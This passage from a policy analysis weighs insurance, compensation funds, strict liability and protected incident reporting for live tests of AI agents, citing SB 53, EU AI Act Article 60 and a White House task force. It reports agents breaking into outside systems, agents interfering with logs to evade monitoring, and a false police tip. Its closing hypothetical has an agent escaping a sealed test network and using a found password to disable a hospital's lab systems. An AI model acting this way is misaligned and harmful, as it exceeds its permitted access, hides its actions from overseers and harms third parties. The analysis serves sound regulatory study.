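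Article 60 covers real-world tests, outside a sandbox, of systems for the high-risk uses that the act lists, such as hiring, education and credit scoring. The developer must get the national authority to approve a test plan, and in some cases can assume approval if the authority doesn't answer within 30 days. A test can last six months and can be extended once for another six. Participants normally have to give informed consent and can withdraw at any time. Qualified people must oversee the test, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. The developer has to report serious incidents and is liable for damage under the ordinary law. Article 60 does not offer the protection from fines that comes with a sandbox.

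These conditions suit a trial of software that ranks job applicants, because the employer can ignore the ranking and the applicants can agree to take part. The conditions fit the accidents of 2026 poorly. A test of a general-purpose model's hacking ability is not normally one of the listed uses, a company whose server an agent might reach by mistake cannot consent in advance, and no one can reverse the copying of private data. Unlike California's rule, neither article requires a minimum amount of insurance.

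The act as adopted in 2024 required member states to have a sandbox running by August 2, 2026, and set the same date for Article 60 to apply. Spain started early, choosing twelve high-risk systems for a pilot sandbox in 2025. Nobody seems to have published a count of tests under Article 60, or any evidence that protection from fines has led a developer to test more.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the main obligations for high-risk systems. For the uses that Article 60 covers, the delay would last until December 2027 at the latest. Postponement makes a sandbox less attractive, because a developer gains little from protection against fines that nobody can yet impose.

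## Ways to reward finding failures before release

A European sandbox spares a developer fines but leaves injured outsiders free to sue. Other reforms would divide the burden differently. They can be compared by whether injured outsiders are compensated, whether the tester still gains from taking care, whether running the test becomes more attractive than skipping it, and whether other developers learn the result. Immunity for testing harm helps only with the third. Strict liability for testing harm helps with the first two but, if adopted alone, can make testing less attractive.

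### Compulsory insurance with public money above it

A legislature could require anyone running a live trial to buy insurance up to a fixed amount, and promise that the government would pay for losses above it. American nuclear power has a more elaborate version, in which each plant's owner buys $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's reactors have to contribute up to about $160 million per reactor, which makes roughly $16 billion available in total. Congress would decide how to handle any losses beyond that.

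This design protects outsiders well if the policy pays without proof of fault, as many drug trial policies do. If the insurer charges careless testers more, the tester also has a reason to prevent losses up to the cap, but not beyond it. Suppose the cap is $100 million and a test has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $10 billion accident. The expected loss is $1 million, but the insurer's share of it is only $10,000. The government could charge the developer for the other $990,000, but it would have to estimate the risk of a kind of accident that has never happened. It could instead cover only tests it had approved in advance.

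Sharing liability across an industry, as nuclear power does, is a partial solution. Reactor owners pay for one another's accidents, so each has a reason to worry about the others' safety. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, they set up their own inspection body. AI developers might be slower to let rivals inspect their test environments, because inspectors could learn a lot about unreleased models.

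A more immediate problem is finding an insurer. General liability policies in the United States cover injuries and damage to tangible property, and for two decades the standard wording has excluded electronic data from the definition of tangible property. An insurer could therefore refuse to pay for files that an agent deleted, even under a policy that doesn't mention AI. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude claims arising from generative AI. Standard policies also exclude harm that the policyholder expected or intended, and insurers and policyholders could dispute whether that covers harm caused by a red team that was trying to make an agent misbehave.

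Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and the start-up Armilla began offering policies backed by Lloyd's underwriters in 2025. These products mainly protect companies against an AI system that performs worse than expected, so they do little for a third party whose server an agent has damaged. Requiring insurance that nobody would sell would in effect ban live trials, so a legislature that made insurance compulsory would probably need to provide a public insurer of last resort from the start.

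### A fund that developers pay for

A compensation fund can pay injured outsiders faster than a lawsuit would, and it still has money if the tester goes bankrupt. Whether it makes testers more careful depends on who ends up paying. The American fund for vaccine injuries collects 75 cents per dose for each disease a vaccine prevents, whatever the manufacturer's safety record. A flat charge may suit vaccines, because manufacturers can often do little about rare side effects, but AI developers can do more about agents that escape.

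The American fund for oil spills is a better model. People with losses from a spill first ask the company responsible to pay. If it hasn't settled within 90 days, they can turn to the fund, and the government then tries to recover the money from the company. An AI fund that worked this way would pay victims promptly and still make the developer bear the cost.

A levy on each live trial would discourage live trials. A levy on revenue would avoid this problem, because a developer would owe the same amount whether or not it ran another test. Under a revenue levy, a small evaluator would pay little into the fund, but having to repay the fund after an accident could still bankrupt the evaluator.

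A fund could also help outsiders who would otherwise never find out that an agent broke into their systems. If the law gave the fund's staff access to developers' logs, they could look for damage and contact the victims. Over time, they would also build the record of past losses that insurers need to set premiums. But a catastrophe would exhaust a fund sized for ordinary break-ins, and a legislature would again have to decide who pays for the remaining losses.

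### Liability before and after release

Insurance and funds make sure victims get paid, but they give a developer little reason to run a test it could skip. Stronger liability after release gives it more reason to test. In the earlier model, a strictly liable developer ran the contained test once it expected to pay for more than a fifth of the harm from deployment.

If a legislature made developers strictly liable for harm done in testing before doing the same for harm done after release, developers would have a reason in the meantime to test less, or to call a live trial an early release. A single rule for harm to outsiders, before or after release, would avoid this. It would also spare courts from deciding when a staged release stopped being a test.

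This design doesn't ensure that other developers learn from the accident. A developer that has paid $10 million for an accident and discovered a serious fault may treat the discovery as a trade secret, especially if its rivals' models probably have the same fault. Strict liability gives the developer a reason to want the information for its own use, but getting it to other developers requires a separate rule.

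### How aviation protects reports

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. The crew had misunderstood how low they could safely fly. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made nearly the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

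The Federal Aviation Administration set up a reporting program in 1975, but pilots were wary of admitting mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses. The following year, NASA, which cannot punish pilots, began receiving the reports instead. NASA's staff remove names and other identifying details, then share the lessons with airlines, manufacturers and other pilots.

The FAA can't use a pilot's report of a mistake to punish that pilot. If it learns of the mistake some other way, it can put the violation on record but will waive the fine or suspension, as long as the pilot filed the report within 10 days, the violation was not deliberate and the pilot has had no violation in the past five years.

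Neither protection covers accidents or crimes. The program also does not limit an injured passenger's right to sue the airline. This last feature matters most for AI testing because it shows that a government can encourage candid reports of mistakes without making victims bear the losses.

An AI version could work in much the same way. A developer would report an escape or a near miss to a neutral office, which would remove the names and warn other developers. Regulators could not base a fine on the report, and plaintiffs could not quote from it in court. Both could still demand the logs and question the engineers, so they would lose very little of the evidence they would have had without the program. This protection is narrower than a privilege for test results, which could keep the tests themselves from the people a model harmed.

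Anonymity would be harder to preserve for AI companies, however. Only a handful of them train frontier models, so rivals might easily guess which one had tested a model with a particular ability, whereas thousands of pilots could have written a given report. Pilots also decide for themselves whether to report, while an engineer at an AI company would probably need permission, unless the program accepted reports directly from employees.

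### Reporting rules in 2026

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, is the main American law on reporting AI incidents. As enacted in 2025, it requires a frontier developer to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The state can seek up to $1 million per violation from large developers. The reports are exempt from public records requests, but from 2027 the office must publish an anonymized summary every year.

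The definition of a critical safety incident leaves out most of what happened in the summer of 2026. Loss of control or theft of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts. The only other category is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents may have met that test by interfering with logs, but an agent that openly broke into a company and copied its database would not.

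*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, argues that California will need to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. It notes that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks, so a narrow definition in one state could spread to others.

The federal government defined incidents more broadly in guidance that NIST and two other agencies published in October. Under this guidance, a control incident occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls, even if nobody outside the company is affected. Hoefer explains that a control near miss is an event that creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident. Actions that an attacker directs do not count. These categories would cover all the break-ins described earlier, but the guidance is voluntary.

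The White House's Super Intelligence Force, which President Donald Trump created in the fall of 2026, has used stronger language. On October 9, its leaders announced that AI companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and remedy any harm, and called this "not optional". They also told Anthropic to provide "remediation services" to the organizations affected and to any Americans harmed. But the statement did not explain how the government would enforce any of this, as Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. At its first official meeting, less than a week later, the task force discussed no new laws or rules, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

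Requiring immediate disclosure can't help much if the developer hasn't noticed the incident. Anthropic's model sent its false tip to the Philadelphia police in July, Anthropic detected it in late September, and the police learned it was false in early October. California's 15-day disclosure deadline would have run from the September discovery. A deadline that runs from discovery gives a developer no reason to search its logs sooner, and may give it a small reason to search later. A regulator could fix this by reducing penalties more the sooner a developer finds an incident after it happens.

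### Leniency for companies that report

By November, the task force was discussing leniency. Early accounts of what it decided differ. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting as 2015 Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Nears* (2026), which relies on Reuters, describes a November 12 discussion of how banks, energy companies and emergency services could report attacks without worrying about legal consequences. That meeting produced no new protection. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, published on a software company's website, reports that officials advised agencies to limit, for at least 12 months, the regulatory liability of AI companies that report incidents.

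The White House then issued a formal memo on December 7 telling agencies to review their policies and "encourage voluntary and proactive information sharing" (Geller, 2026, *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing*). Agencies have 12 months to do this and should propose ways to reduce the liability that reporting can bring (Stan, 2026, *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months to boost cyber threat*). Companies remain responsible for fixing the flaws they report.

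The memo seems to be mainly for companies that suffer attacks, such as power and water utilities. It isn't clear how an agency would treat an AI developer that reports an attack by its own agent, or how far the protection would go. An agency might promise not to use a company's report against it, as the FAA does. Or it might promise not to penalize the company for the incident, which would reward a careless developer for reporting it. In either case, the agencies can waive only their own penalties and, like the EPA, can't stop a victim from suing.

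Congress does have that power, and used it in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which blocks lawsuits over certain kinds of network monitoring and over sharing information about cyber threats. According to the text on GovInfo, states also generally can't use the shared information to regulate a company's lawful activities. Much like the aviation model, the law protects the act of sharing, so a company can't use it to escape a claim for a break-in that its own agent committed.

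The law was due to expire on December 11, 2026. The News International's *White House sends urgent message to private sector over cyber threat information* (2026) describes the memo as a temporary fix in case Congress does not renew the law, but a memo can't replace the law's protection from private lawsuits. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that banks, utilities and other industries want the protections to last through 2035.

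NIST's workshop slides *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguish information sharing from incident reporting. Sharing is a continuing exchange among developers, researchers and governments, while reporting is a formal notice to a designated authority. A legislature could protect sharing generously, because its purpose is to help others avoid the same mistakes. The legislature has less reason to protect a notice that a company must file anyway.

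Reducing fines for developers that report their own faults encourages reporting only if the discount is large enough. Suppose a regulator can fine a developer $10 million for a serious fault, and would discover one such fault in five without the developer's help. A developer that keeps quiet expects to pay $2 million on average. Halving the fine for reported faults would still leave it paying $5 million if it came forward, so the discount would have to exceed 80% before reporting saved it money. This may be one reason why American factories mostly reported minor violations to the EPA. A developer that never runs the test has nothing to report, so even a complete waiver gives it no reason to look unless it fears that someone else will find the fault.

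Companies may also hesitate to report failures because of who receives the reports. Pilots trusted NASA because it could not punish them. One of the task force's leaders is the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, an agency that sues companies, and another, the defense official Emil Michael, is designing the reporting system. The Commerce Department's center for testing AI models might be a more neutral recipient, though PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about its independence.

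### Evaluators inside the companies

The more likely outsiders are to discover a fault, the smaller the discount a developer needs to report it. In the example above, if the chance of discovery rose from 20% to 70%, a discount of just over 30% would be enough. One way to raise the chance of discovery is to put independent evaluators inside the company.

Anthropic began doing this in October 2026. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had given a team from METR employee-like access and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and had begun talks with Hugging Face, which had itself been an outside party in another organization's test.

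Сизов (2026) reported in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that METR's six researchers have company laptops, office space and access to internal tools. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove certain kinds of information, including customer data, details of model designs and communications protected by attorney-client privilege. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a deletion was justified. Because privileged material can be removed, a developer that ran its most alarming tests through lawyers might be able to keep the results out of METR's reports.

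This access makes other people more likely to learn of a fault, but it does not by itself compensate anyone. It isn't clear who would pay if an embedded evaluator's test damaged an outsider's computers. If the evaluator was following the developer's instructions on the developer's equipment, a court might hold the developer responsible as though the evaluator were an employee. If the evaluator designed and ran the test independently, the victim might have to sue a nonprofit that couldn't pay. American courts generally don't let a company escape liability for abnormally dangerous work by hiring a contractor, but that rule would help the victim only if courts put AI tests in that category.

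The simplest solution is for the developer to accept liability for any harm to outsiders from tests on its systems and to indemnify the evaluator, except for deliberate misconduct. The indemnity should not depend on what the evaluator publishes. Otherwise the developer could threaten to withdraw it from an evaluator about to release an embarrassing report.

### Paying for tests or requiring them

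Bounties pay people only for the faults they find, so a researcher who spends a month on a model and finds none gets nothing. This works fairly well for jailbreaks, since typing prompts costs little and somebody usually succeeds, but poorly for a connected test of thousands of agents, which is expensive even if nothing goes wrong. A bounty for dramatic failures could also tempt people to run dangerous tests, so whoever offers it should require the tester to be insured.

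A public funder could pay for tests before anyone knows what they will find. It might pay half the cost in advance and half when the developer publishes the results. The developer would then receive the full amount even if a careful test found nothing, but only half if it kept the results secret. Publication may have to wait until developers have fixed the fault, and some findings would be too useful to criminals to publish in detail. In those cases, the funder could pay the second half once the developer had privately informed its rivals.

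A government can also run the tests itself, but that could leave outsiders worse off. Emergent reports that the NSA and the Commerce Department's center test models before release under a voluntary program. Victims generally can't sue the federal government without proving fault, so an outsider harmed by a careful government test might receive nothing. If a legislature wanted strict liability for private tests, it would make sense for the government to accept the same liability for its own.

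A legal duty to test has an advantage over all of these payments because it removes the option of not testing. Strict liability can then change how carefully developers run the required tests, but it can't reduce their number. Drug companies already have such a duty, which helps explain why some moved their trials from India to other countries instead of abandoning them.

However, a developer can satisfy the duty with an easy test. A regulator could specify the tools the agents must have and how long they must run, but developers would soon learn to pass a fixed test. An outside evaluator who chose new scenarios each time would be harder to prepare for. The duty would also need to be limited to the most capable models, or it would mostly burden small companies whose agents can't break into anything.

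### A test that damages a hospital

Suppose a developer takes every precaution that other developers take and runs 2,000 agents in a sealed copy of a company's network. One agent gets out through an unknown flaw in a network switch, finds a password for a hospital's remote-access system and uses it. While searching for more passwords, it disables the software that handles laboratory results. The hospital postpones operations and turns ambulances away for two days. It loses $7 million in income and spends $3 million restoring its systems, and two patients suffer $2 million in harm because their treatment came too late. The developer discovers that its model treats finding a password as permission to use it.

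| Rule | Who bears the $12 million loss | Who learns about the fault | What the developer probably does next time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence, as now | Mostly the hospital, its patients and its insurer | The developer and California | Fixes the switch and otherwise tests as before |
| Immunity for tests | The hospital, its patients and its insurer | The developer and California | Tests as before |
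| Compulsory insurance | The developer's insurer | The developer, its insurer and California | Adds whatever safeguards the insurer demands |
| Developers' fund with recovery | The fund at first, then the developer | The developer and California, and the other contributors if the fund circulates reports | Buys a better seal |
| Strict liability before and after release, with protected reporting | The developer | All frontier developers and California | Buys a better seal and tests again |

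California appears in every row because patients suffered bodily injury, so the developer would have to report the accident under SB 53. If no patients had been injured, the developer might not have to report it.

Under negligence law, the hospital would struggle to prove that the developer should have known about the switch. Even if it succeeded, a court might not award the $7 million in lost income. The hospital's cyber insurance might cover some of the loss, and its insurer could then sue the developer to get the money back. But the insurer would have only the hospital's claim, so it would face the same difficulty in proving fault.

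The insurance, fund and strict liability rows assume that the law makes the developer liable for purely financial losses as well as injuries and property damage. If it didn't, the hospital might still bear more than half the loss.

The last row depends on liability after release. Suppose that, without the test, the developer would have released the model and the fault would have disabled one hospital a month, causing $144 million of harm in a year. The test cost the developer $12 million in damages. If it expected to pay for half of the harm after release, the test saved it $72 million, so it would have good reason to test the next model too, in a better-sealed environment. If it expected to pay for only 5%, the test saved it $7.2 million, less than the damages, and it might reasonably conclude that skipping the test would have been better financially.

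Protected reporting would work alongside the hospital's claim. Within ten days, the developer would send a neutral office a report on the switch and on the model's tendency to use passwords it finds. Other developers would check whether they owned the same switch and whether their models behaved the same way. In return, regulators would not fine the developer for anything it had reported, unless the developer had been reckless. The hospital's lawyers could not use the report, but under strict liability they would normally need only the developer's logs.

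Suppose the agent had only copied patient records and left everything running. The hospital might never notice, and nobody would ask the insurer or the fund for money. California's law might not require a report, since nobody suffered bodily injury. So any of these designs would also need a rule requiring developers to search their logs after each test and notify everyone whose systems their agents entered.
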